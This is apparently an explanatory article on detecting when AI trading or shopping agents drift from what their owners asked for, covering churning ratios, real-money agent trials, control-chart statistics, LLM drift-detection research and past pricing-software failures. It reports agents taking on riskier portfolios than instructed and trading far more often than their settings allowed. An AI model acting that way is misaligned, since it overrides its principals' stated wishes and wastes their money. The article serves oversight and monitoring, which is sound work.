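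The account's returns in the first three months match only one set of weights: 60% bonds, 40% other shares and no technology shares, the cautious mix the owner asked for. The returns in the last three months match only 20% bonds, 20% other shares and 60% technology shares. The owner may be delighted, because the account gained 3.7% from October to December, when the original mix would have gained 2.0%. But a 30% fall in technology shares would now reduce the account's value by 18%, even if nothing else lost value.

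Real returns never fit this exactly, so Sharpe estimated the weights from 60 months of returns at a time, then moved the window forward to see whether they changed. A long window reacts slowly because it gives roughly the average of the styles within it. After three months of the new mix, a 60-month window would put technology at only about 3%.

Daily returns solve much of this problem, although they don't help estimate average profit, so a 2% yearly shortfall could still go undetected for a lifetime. Each day adds evidence about whether the account moves with technology shares. Suppose those shares typically move 1% a day independently of the other asset classes, and the account's unexplained movement is typically 0.3% a day. After 60 trading days, the standard error of the technology weight is about 0.3/√60 ≈ 0.04, or four percentage points. A shift in that weight from zero to 60% would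 therefore be clear within three months.

Style analysis shows what a portfolio behaves like, which may differ from what it owns. In Sharpe's model, funds that invested in utility companies resembled a mixture of shares and bonds, because regulation kept the companies' revenues steady. The asset classes also have to cover the risk that worries the owner. Sharpe's twelve classes did not include technology, so a technology fund would have appeared as a blend of the others. If an agent borrows or bets on falling prices, the analysis needs different restrictions on the weights, since the true weights can be negative or exceed 100%.

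Human managers' styles do drift. Sharpe found that Fidelity's Magellan Fund moved steadily from small companies toward large growth companies during the 1980s. It had grown to about $14 billion, and a fund of that size has trouble putting much money into very small firms. The Vanguard fund's style hardly changed. Two funds are too few to show how common style drift is, but Magellan's case shows that a portfolio's style can change for an understandable reason, without anyone intending to ignore the investors' wishes.

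### Counting what the trading costs

An agent can hold the right assets and still waste money by buying and selling them too often. Regulators have long dealt with brokers who do this to earn commissions, a practice called *churning*. An enforcement official at FINRA, the organization that oversees American brokers, named two main indicators:

- turnover = purchases in a year ÷ average account value
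- cost-to-equity = trading costs in a year ÷ average account value

If an agent buys $300,000 of investments in a year for a $50,000 account, the account's turnover is 6. If the trading costs $6,000, the account's cost-to-equity ratio is 12%, so the investments must earn 12% for the owner to break even.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* states that a turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% generally indicates excessive trading, but that no single test is decisive and lower ratios have also supported findings against brokers. A study guide from Open Exam Prep gives a stricter rule of thumb, in which a turnover of 2 suggests churning, 4 creates a presumption of it and 6 is conclusive. FINRA is less absolute because the verdict depends on the customer's circumstances.

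The example account reaches one of FINRA's guideposts but not the other. The two ratios are linked by the cost of each dollar of purchases, including the eventual sale:

cost-to-equity = turnover × cost per dollar bought.

Here that cost is 2 cents per dollar, so a turnover of 6 costs 12% a year. At a tenth of a cent, the same turnover would cost 0.6%, so a test based only on cost can miss a great deal of activity when trading is cheap. The guideposts are also far too loose for this owner. An agent that only has to keep a portfolio near 60% bonds and 40% shares should rarely need to replace more than a fraction of it in a year, so a turnover of 1 would be a reason to ask questions.

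The number of trades is a poor substitute for turnover or the cost-to-equity ratio. ThinkAdvisor's *Rep Churned Senior Business Owner's Account, Violated Reg BI* (2024) describes a broker who recommended 58 transactions over about two and a half years, or around two a month. They were large enough to produce a turnover of 23 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 104%. Ascensus' *FINRA Issues First Reg BI Enforcement Action* describes another case, in which more than 350 trades cost a customer over $54,000 on an average balance of less than $30,000.

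Both ratios can be applied to software because neither requires proof of a motive. An agent earns no commission, but it may trade too much because of a badly worded prompt, and the platform it trades on may profit from those trades.

### Trials with thousands of accounts

The largest published trial with real money ran from February 26 to March 18, 2026, on DX Research Group's first platform. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how 3,505 owners each funded an agent with ether, a cryptocurrency. The agents traded twelve *memecoins*, tokens whose value depends mostly on popularity, and paid 2.3% on every trade. Owners could adjust five settings and write a strategy, but could not pick individual trades.

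Barton and colleagues' later paper reports that the median account ended with about 49% of its starting value and that 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Owners together still withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so some large or successful accounts must have done far better than the median. Memecoins are extremely risky, and the organizers periodically eliminated the weakest one, so an account losing half its value isn't evidence that its agent disobeyed.

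The owners' settings did affect how often agents traded. At the lowest activity setting, agents traded in 2.8% of the rounds in which they were asked for a decision, compared with 16.8% at the highest. With 12 to 15 rounds an hour, the highest setting meant roughly 50 trades a day. If each trade used only 2% of the account, the agent would trade the account's whole value daily and lose almost 40% of it to fees in 21 days, with a cost-to-equity ratio of more than 800% a year. Barton and colleagues don't report actual turnover or cost-to-equity ratios, which would have shown how many accounts came close to this.

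Before the launch, small changes in the prompt broke the connection between agents' settings and their trades. When the developers gave the model numerical guidance on how often to hold back, agents on the highest activity setting traded in only 8.3% of rounds, compared with 10.7% for agents on the middle setting. Moving the sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of decisions that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. An owner would have seen only that an agent traded more or less than expected. The developers found the cause because they kept the full prompt, reasoning and outcome for each decision.

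The activity and trade-size settings only influenced the agent's choice, but software outside the model enforced some limits, rejecting any trade above the owner's maximum size. On the second platform, which ran from June 2026, written strategies often overrode the activity setting, and agents traded far more often than their owners had configured.

In one week of August, 15% of that platform's active agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The agents also had about four times as much money at risk relative to their account size. The comparison is rough because it covers only a week and the human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favor successful traders. Up to late July, the agents lost $217,000 at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 with no fees, so a cost-to-equity test would have accounted for about a third of the losses.

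In the real-money trial, owners who specified when to sell or which settings to change made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who only asked the agent to outperform. The instructions weren't assigned at random, so the owners who gave specific ones may have been more skilled investors to begin with. Even if specific instructions don't make a profit more likely, they let someone check whether the agent followed them.

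### What brokers and regulators have done

Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported in May that the American broker Robinhood would let ordinary investors open a separate share-trading account for an agent. The agent can reach only the money deposited there, which caps the loss but doesn't prevent the agent from drifting from the investor's goals. By late October, customers held more than $250 million in such accounts, less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The executives described growing use but gave no turnover, cost or return figures for the agents, although Robinhood has the data to calculate all three.

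Regulators have mostly applied existing rules. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from December 2025, warns that agents may act beyond what the user intended and that their decisions can be hard to trace. It suggests that brokers consider how to track agents' actions, when to require human approval and how to restrict what agents do. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from January 2026, defines "trade execution agents" but creates no new requirements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has taken a similar approach. In a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, its chairman said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of tools they deploy and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use.

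It is less clear who is responsible when the customer connects an agent that another company built. FINRA's rule on excessive trading applies to transactions that a broker recommends, and here the broker may not have recommended any. Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, led a June 23 letter asking the SEC about this and other gaps. The letter's 13 questions cover limits on funding, positions and order sizes; transaction records; and whether a broker can escape its duties by calling the agent a third-party tool, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026). Elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by August 13, two weeks after the letter's deadline.

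Brokers wouldn't need new technology to run the basic checks. When FINRA investigates a churned account, it already asks whether the firm gave supervisors tools to identify accounts with high turnover or cost-to-equity ratios. The same tools could flag an agent's account and alert its owner, whoever built the agent. Checking whether a portfolio is still cautious would also require a record of what the owner asked for.

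## Statistical detection of small, lasting shifts

A broker's software can flag an account that trades six times its value in a year, because that figure is far from normal. A household that pays 5% too much on every purchase is harder to flag, because paying $21 for a $20 item looks ordinary and the pattern is unusual only across many purchases. Factories had the same problem with machines that slowly went out of adjustment while every part still passed inspection. Engineers addressed it with *control charts*, which are rules for deciding when a series of measurements has moved away from its normal level. The same rules can be applied to an agent's spending.

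### Why a rule about single purchases is slow

Suppose the household's software divides each price the agent pays by an independent benchmark, the going price for the same item elsewhere. A good agent pays the going price on average. As in the audit example, individual purchases vary around the average with a standard deviation σ (sigma) of 10%.

Walter Shewhart introduced the first control chart in 1924. Its usual rule raises an alarm when one observation lies more than three standard deviations from the normal average, which here means a price more than 30% above or below the going rate. If the variation follows a bell curve, a normal purchase has a 0.27% chance of crossing those limits, so false alarms occur on average once every 1/0.0027 ≈ 370 purchases. The average number of purchases until an alarm, true or false, is called the *average run length*.

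If the agent starts overpaying by 5%, or half a standard deviation, the chance that a purchase crosses a limit rises only to 0.64%. The average wait for an alarm is then still 155 purchases, or about 16 weeks at ten a week, and about one household in seven would have no alarm after 300 purchases.

The three-sigma rule is slow because it uses only the latest purchase. Bourazas (2026) points out in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that Shewhart charts discard recent history. If an agent pays the going rate on average, the chance of twenty purchases in a row above it is roughly one in a million. The rule does not flag such a streak unless at least one of the purchases is 30% or more above the going rate.

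### Adding up small deviations

Two other charts use the history. Let x(t) be the excess on purchase t in standard deviations, so that 5% too much is 0.5. The *exponentially weighted moving average* is

Z(t) = L x(t) + (1 − L) Z(t − 1), with Z(0) = 0,

where L is the weight on the newest purchase. If L is 0.05, the latest purchase counts for 5% of the average, the one before it for 4.75%, and so on. The chart raises an alarm when Z goes beyond ±c√(L/(2 − L)), where c sets how often false alarms occur.

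Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated run lengths for many versions of this chart. With L = 0.05 and c = 2.615, the limit is 0.42 standard deviations, so the household would get an alarm once the weighted average excess passed about 4.2%. On average, false alarms come every 500 purchases, and a lasting 5% overpayment triggers an alarm after 28.8 purchases. A rule that checks each purchase separately, with equally rare false alarms, takes an average of 201 purchases to detect the same overpayment.

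The statistician E. S. Page published the other chart, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM, in 1954. It starts from S(0) = 0 and follows

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k),

with an alarm when S(t) exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary variation from building up. A two-sided version runs a second sum on −x(t) to detect falls, which could matter if the agent began buying worse goods at lower prices.

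Here are eight invented purchases with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Purchase | Excess over the going price | x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −4% | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 6% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 17% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.6 (alarm) |

After the second purchase the sum would have been −0.2, so it resets to zero. No purchase comes close to the 30% limit. The alarm comes quickly because the average excess is almost 12%, far more than the half-sigma shift above.

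The sum also gives a rough estimate of when the change began and how large it is. The sum last rose from zero at purchase 3, and the six purchases since then average k + S/6 = 0.5 + 5.6/6 ≈ 1.43 standard deviations, or 14% too much. Such size estimates tend to be too high, because a run of unusually high prices helped trigger the alarm.

The allowance k comes from a comparison of two explanations for each price. If δ is the shift the owner wants to detect, the logarithm of how much better the shift explains an observation x than no shift does is

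δx − δ²/2 = δ(x − δ/2).

With k = δ/2, the sum therefore accumulates evidence for a shift. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative keeps months of good purchases from offsetting later evidence of drift and delaying an alarm.

### Run lengths in a standard table

The figures below come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, except for the quarter-sigma row. That row comes from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide by the statistics-software company JMP. The guide's other values closely match the chapter's. The cumulative sum is two-sided, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

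| Lasting overpayment | Shift | Three-sigma rule | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 370 purchases | 465 purchases |
| 2.5% | 0.25σ | 281 | 139 |
| 5% | 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 10% | 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 20% | 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For a 5% overpayment, the household would wait about four weeks for an alarm instead of 16 and lose $38 instead of $155. It would also get fewer false alarms. The three-sigma rule is faster only for shifts above about 2.5σ. An owner can run both, since a single $60 bag of coffee should trigger an alarm immediately.

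The choice of benchmark matters more than the choice of chart. If the household monitored raw prices, which have a standard deviation of 40% across items, a 5% overpayment would shift the average by only an eighth of a standard deviation. The same cumulative sum would then take about 305 purchases on average to raise an alarm, compared with 465 to raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong.

### Delay against false alarms

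Lowering h makes the chart detect shifts sooner but also raises more false alarms. Documentation from the R Project, which distributes free statistical software, includes published figures for h = 4. On average, a half-sigma shift then takes 26.6 purchases to trigger an alarm instead of 38, but false alarms come every 168 purchases instead of every 465. The household would save about $11 each time the agent began overpaying by 5%, but would have to investigate a false alarm every 17 weeks.

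Changing k can help more. As Bourazas explains, the best k is half the shift the owner wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 29 purchases on average, and false alarms occur about once every 370 purchases.

No rule can do much better than Page's cumulative sum by a standard that the mathematician Gary Lorden used in 1971. Lorden considered every rule whose false alarms are at least γ observations apart on average, and judged each by its average delay when the change comes at the moment that makes this delay longest. As γ grows, the cumulative sum's delay approaches the shortest that any such rule can achieve, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) reports that George Moustakides proved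 in 1986 that the cumulative sum is exactly optimal by this standard for any γ above 1.

Both results assume that observations are independent, that the change is sudden and that its size is known. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls Lorden's measure of delay pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful data before the change. For the cumulative sum, that means S is at zero when the change begins. This assumption adds little to the delay here. In the R Project's figures for h = 4, detection takes 26.6 purchases on average when S starts at zero, and 25.2 when the chart has already been running for a long time.

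False alarms can be made fifty times rarer without tripling the time it takes to detect a small shift, which makes it practical to monitor many accounts at once. Lucas and Saccucci list the best weighted average for detecting a half-sigma shift at each of several false-alarm rates. The one that gives a false alarm every 100 observations on average detects the shift after an average of 17.3 observations, and the one that gives a false alarm every 5,000 takes 47.7.

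### A baseline that follows the drift

A household without outside prices might let its software learn what is normal from the agent's own purchases. A common method uses the same weighted average as before, but now as the baseline. After each purchase at price p(t), the software updates the baseline B:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + L[p(t) − B(t − 1)].

Suppose the price rises steadily by s per purchase. Let g(t) = p(t) − B(t − 1) be the gap between a new price and the baseline before the update. The next gap is

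g(t + 1) = p(t) + s − B(t − 1) − L g(t) = (1 − L) g(t) + s.

The gap stops growing when g = (1 − L)g + s, which gives

g = s/L.

In the running example, s is 0.05% of the original price. With L = 5%, the gap reaches 0.5% after 14 purchases and levels off at 0.05%/0.05 = 1%, even though prices rise by 25% over the year. A gap of 1% is a tenth of a standard deviation, so the three-sigma rule would raise an alarm about every 353 purchases instead of every 370. The cumulative sum would do no better, because with k = 0.5 it falls by 0.4 on an average purchase and keeps returning to zero.

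The course notes *Exponential Smoothing Methods* derive a lag of (1 − L)s/L, or 0.95% here, because they measure the gap after the baseline includes the new price. *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, from the handbook of the American standards agency NIST, gives an example in which the data rise from 6.4 to 22.4 but the forecast for the last point reaches only 15.4, even with a weight of 30%.

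A plain average of the last m purchases has the same weakness. Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* gives its lag as (m + 1)/2 periods, so an average of the last 39 purchases is 20 purchases behind, which again makes the gap 1%. Averaging the last 500 would widen the gap to 12.5%, but the software would need a year of purchases, and a legitimate price change would look abnormal for months.

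Better forecasting makes steady price increases harder to detect. *Exponential Smoothing Methods* also describes second-order smoothing, which estimates the slope of the trend and corrects for the lag. The gap between forecast and actual values then shrinks to zero on average, because the forecast already includes the price increases. The slope itself would be useful to the owner, because it shows that prices are rising by 25% a year.

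The same drift is easy to detect against a fixed reference. If the agent pays the going price at first and then 0.05% more with each purchase, x(t) = 0.005t. Ignoring noise, the cumulative sum stays at zero until x exceeds k = 0.5, after 100 purchases. It then grows by 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on, reaching 0.005 × n(n + 1)/2 after n more purchases. This passes h = 5 at n = 45, so the alarm is raised at purchase 145, when prices are up 7.25%.

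Noise makes the alarm come sooner on average, because a few unusually high prices can push the sum over the limit early. The R Project's documentation gives results for this rate of drift, using one-sided charts that all have a false alarm about once every 1,730 purchases. With k = 0.5, the average wait is 98.6 purchases. By then, about ten weeks in, prices are up 5% and the household has overpaid by roughly $50. With k = 0.25, the average wait is 86.6 purchases. A rule that judges each purchase separately, with equally rare false alarms, would take about 185.

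Drift ten times slower, at 0.005% per purchase, takes 412 purchases to trigger an alarm with k = 0.5, by which time prices are only about 2% up. Slower drift takes longer to detect but has raised prices less by the time of the alarm. It goes undetected because of its slowness only if the reference moves too, or if an error in the reference is as large as the drift.

The reference needs occasional updating because both the agent and the household may change for good reasons. The owner could reset it on set dates, after independently checking a few purchases, instead of letting software adjust it after every purchase. Resetting it every 13 weeks without a check would still leave time to detect the original drift in most cases, but would usually hide the drift ten times slower.

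### Seasons, inflation and scarce data

Inflation can also trigger false alarms. If the household used January's prices as its reference and all groceries became 3% more expensive over the year, the chart with k = 0.5 would raise an alarm after roughly 37 weeks. Dividing by the current going price removes the effect of inflation and most seasonal changes, such as expensive strawberries in winter.

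When there is no market price to compare against, software has to learn seasonal patterns from past purchases. *Exponential Smoothing Methods* describes a model that splits each observation into a level, a trend, a seasonal part and noise. The model needs data from at least one full cycle, so during a household's first year it could not distinguish a December increase caused by the holidays from one caused by the agent. The trend part would also absorb slow drift in spending.

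The run lengths above assume that the normal average is known exactly. If the household estimates it from the first 50 purchases, the standard error is 10%/√50 ≈ 1.4%. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the upper sum would produce a false alarm about every 300 purchases instead of every 930. A longer trial period would reduce the error, but any drift during the trial would be included in the estimated average.

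Some owners buy too rarely for these methods to work. A family whose agent books four flights a year would need more than nine years to make the 38 purchases needed to detect a half-sigma shift. Charting each grocery product separately also slows detection. If a household buys one bag of coffee a week, a half-sigma shift in coffee prices takes 38 weeks to trigger an alarm.

Purchases may also depend on one another. An agent that finds a sale may buy at the low price for weeks, then pay the full price for weeks. If ρ is the correlation between one purchase and the next, and it fades at a steady rate after that, the variance of a long average is about

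(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

times as large as for independent purchases. At ρ = 0.5 it is three times as large, and limits from a standard table would produce many more false alarms. Averaging purchases by week reduces the dependence. The owner could also set h by trying it on several months of purchases that an audit had found satisfactory, without changing their order.

Even a perfect price chart would not show a switch to a coffee the household doesn't want. The household could instead chart its blind re-choices, scoring 1 when it picks a different product from the agent and 0 when it picks the same one. But if the true mismatch rate rose from 10% to 20%, the shift would be a third of a standard deviation. The standard two-sided chart would need roughly 85 re-choices to detect it, which would take more than a year and a half at one a week.

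### Many accounts at once

A false alarm every 465 purchases is tolerable for one household, which would get about one a year. A company that monitored a million such households would get about 21,500 false alarms a week from ten million purchases. Charting twenty measures for each purchase, such as price, package size and delivery cost, would increase the number of false alarms up to twentyfold, and by less if the measures were correlated.

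The company could raise the limit. To get only 100 false alarms a week, it would need each account to average 100,000 purchases between false alarms. By a standard approximation, a one-sided cumulative sum with k = 0.25 achieves this at h ≈ 17.7, and then takes about 67 purchases, or about seven weeks, to detect a 5% overpayment. That is slower than a household could manage alone, but less than half the 16 weeks the three-sigma rule takes.

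The company could also pool the accounts to look for a shared cause, such as an update that makes every agent overpay by 1%. One household would need about 785 purchases, more than a year and a half's worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. With N households making m purchases each, the standard error of the average excess is

σ/√(Nm).

For 1,000 households making ten purchases each, the standard error of the average excess is 10%/√10,000 = 0.1%, so a 1% overpayment is ten standard errors after one week. If all the households had the slow drift of the running example, the average excess would be only 0.28% in the first week, but 0.78%, or almost eight standard errors, in the second. The company could detect the drift when each household had overpaid by about $2.

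This works only if the company pools the right accounts. Suppose a seller raises its prices by 5% and only ten of the 1,000 households buy from it. The average across all households rises by 0.05%, which is half a standard error and too small to detect. Across the 100 purchases made by those ten households, the 5% increase is five standard errors. The company therefore has to group purchases by seller, product and agent version, but each extra grouping raises the chance of a false alarm.

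Shared shocks also make small shifts harder to detect. For example, a delay in updating the benchmark could make every household appear to overpay in the same week. If the errors of any two purchases have a correlation of 0.01, the standard error of the average can't fall below σ√0.01 = 1%, however many households take part. The slow drift's excess of 0.78% in the second week would then be too small to distinguish from noise.

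A comparison group solves much of this problem. If the company gives a new version of the agent to a random half of the households, shared shocks affect both halves and cancel out in the difference between their averages. With 500 households in each half, the standard error of that difference is about 0.2% after a week. The comparison can show that the new version pays more than the old one, but it can't reveal a fault that both have.

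The company that runs the agent is best placed to do all this, since it has the most complete records and decides who gets an update. Card networks and banks have more customers, but without item details they could not tell whether a household paid higher prices or bought more. A large retailer knows its own prices and products but not what the same household bought elsewhere.

Owners could also pool their data through a consumer organization. Each household would have to report only how many purchases it made, how much it paid above the going price on average, and which version of the agent it used, not what it bought. A thousand households would be enough to detect the shared 1% overpayment within a week, if shared shocks were small or some households still had the old version.

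### Detecting changes in AI agents' behavior

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes scoring each interaction, estimating how the score normally behaves and applying an alarm rule to the sequence. Xie stresses that the scores will usually depend on one another, because users' reactions to earlier answers affect later requests. The paper also cites work on control charts for groups of agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn or face changing inputs. This is a reason to reset a shopping agent's baseline deliberately, since updating it automatically would make it a trailing baseline again.

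Limits that work for one model may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules for detecting drift on GPT-4o-mini, then tested them unchanged on Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, using conversations with and without a planned drift. A cumulative sum detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma within 33 turns. A simpler threshold on another measure did barely better than random flagging with Llama, where it flagged 11 of the 18 drifting conversations and 6 of the 12 without drift. With Gemma, it flagged 16 of the 18 and 3 of the 12.

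These were short conversations with older models, not months of purchases, so the detection rates are weak evidence about shopping. The failure to transfer is more relevant, because a company that replaces the model behind its agent may need to measure normal behavior again before it can trust the alarms. The update is also a likely source of drift. Running the old and new versions side by side would avoid defining normal behavior by the new version's first weeks.

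A model's behavior can also change without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. An earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Any test for drift needs such a figure, because detecting a change smaller than a model's ordinary inconsistency takes many repetitions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, none of the earlier studies it reviews states how small a change its method could measure.

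Other proposals monitor how an agent works as well as what it produces. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an "Agent Stability Index" that combines twelve measures, including which tools an agent uses, in what order and with what settings. If a shopping agent stopped visiting price-comparison sites, the index might change before the prices it paid rose. But the index measures stability, so an agent that had always overpaid would score well. Some of its measures also compare successive time windows, which can miss slow change for the same reason a trailing baseline can.

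*Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but begins to do so for different reasons. A chart of the approval rate would not show the change. The paper proposes monitoring the agent's written reasoning for large, sustained changes, but acknowledges that this reasoning is only a proxy for what drives its decisions. The average price a household pays could also stay flat if its agent began to choose products by bestseller badge instead of by the household's taste, provided both kinds of product cost the same. Charting the share of purchases that carry a badge would detect that change without relying on the agent's explanation, but someone would first have to suspect that badges mattered.

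## How runaway pricing and trading software was noticed

In the best-known failures of pricing and trading software, people noticed a ridiculous price, a flood of orders or a fast-growing position. None of these failures was caught by a control chart. Three of them lasted between 45 minutes and a few weeks. A fourth, at the property company Zillow, lasted months and looked like success for part of that time.

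### A $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen checked the page every day until the pattern in the prices became clear.

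Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price rose to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If p(t) is profnath's price after t rounds, then

p(t + 1) = 0.9983 × 1.270589 × p(t) ≈ 1.268 p(t), so p(t) ≈ p(0) × 1.268ᵗ.

The product of the two multipliers is greater than one, so each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the prices doubled roughly every three days. Eight rounds raised bordeebook's price from $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

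Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't have the book and charged enough to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered one. Neither seller had set a maximum price. On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, presumably because someone at profnath had checked the price. Eisen mentions no sale at the inflated prices, so the mistake may have done the sellers no harm beyond a few weeks without a sale.

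An absurd price can go unnoticed while nobody wants to buy the product. Nobody recorded when the price spiral began, but if it started at $106.23 and grew at a constant rate, the price passed $1,000 within ten days and then climbed for another month before Eisen's colleague saw it.

The same mechanism can also make prices drift slowly. If the product of the multipliers had been 1.001, a $35 book would have cost about $50 after a year of daily repricing, and Eisen would have had no reason to send the author a screenshot.

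### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which then had no way to stop.

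In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The code reused a flag, an on-off setting that had once activated an old trading function called Power Peg. A technician missed one of the servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 45 minutes, Knight unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million.

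Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight employees 97 emails that described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't review them. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. This resembles what sociologists call the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to warning signs that have not yet led to disaster.

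People inside and outside Knight noticed the problem almost immediately after trading began. Senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alarm and couldn't stop the orders. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, 2012) reports that New York Stock Exchange officials contacted Knight within minutes. By the third minute, trading in all stocks on the exchange was 116% above the previous week's average. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange first called Knight at about 9:35 and called several more times before deciding to shut it off.

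Finding the cause took much longer than noticing the problem. While looking for it, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident, including when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### Goods for a penny

RepricerExpress, a company based in Derry, Northern Ireland, sold software that adjusted prices for independent sellers on Amazon's British site. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday, December 12, 2014, the software cut the prices of thousands of items to as little as a penny. Fortune (2014) described a self-reinforcing loop, which would mean that prices fell through the same kind of feedback that had pushed the book's price up. The company hadn't explained the cause by that Sunday, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers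 badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014).

Some sellers learned from other people that their prices were wrong. Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, told The Guardian (*Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices to 1p*) that a competitor called to ask whether he realized all his listings were at a penny. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders. Others noticed the orders themselves. Judith Blackford, who sold fancy dress costumes, suddenly received 150 orders, and Stephen Palmer got emails about penny sales that included 59 mobile phones for one customer. A seller who commented on a ChannelX (2014) article spotted a single wrong price by luck and quickly set the affected items' stock to zero.

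The total loss is unclear. Amazon said it had canceled the vast majority of the orders, but its warehouses had already shipped some. Craig Constantinides, who owned a video game retailer, told Channel 4 News that his company had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for £146.59. Blackford guessed that she would lose £15,000 to £20,000.

Sellers also had some warning of this risk. A fault in another repricing service had reportedly affected 100 merchants in 2012, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*. Amazon already had rules to catch likely pricing errors, but sellers could opt out of all of them at once. A week before the later fault, Amazon had told sellers that it would end this option in January. Sellers would then have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product or accept Amazon's default rules. Another commenter on ChannelX's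 article objected that setting minimums for thousands of listings would take weeks, which may help explain why some sellers had none.

A third commenter gave a secondhand account of a slower way to lose money with repricing software. A seller had told a radio program that he deliberately lowered his prices so that rivals' software would follow. Once the rivals had sold out at thin margins, he raised his prices again. The rivals might never have noticed, because their goods were selling quickly and their software was following the rules they had set.

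### Zillow's slower failure

Zillow, which runs an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through Zillow Offers. It used software to help price the homes, made light repairs and tried to resell them quickly. At first, local real estate agents estimated prices to compare with the software's, and a team at headquarters vetted the offers, according to BloombergQuint. In February 2021, Zillow introduced automatic initial offers in some markets. This removed the pricing expert from that step, according to an investors' complaint summarized in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022).

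Excessive profits were an early sign of trouble at Zillow. Executives noticed them in the spring of 2021, according to *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021). Zillow could have treated them as evidence that its forecasts were unreliable. Instead, the record quarterly profit of $52 million made it more confident, and it bought homes even faster (Fortune, 2022).

A rising market can hide overpayment. Suppose a company pays 5% too much for a house and sells it four months later. If prices rise by 2% a month, the company still makes about 3% before costs, but if prices stay flat, it loses about 5%. It overpaid by the same amount in both cases, and only comparing the price with the house's value on the day of purchase would reveal this early.

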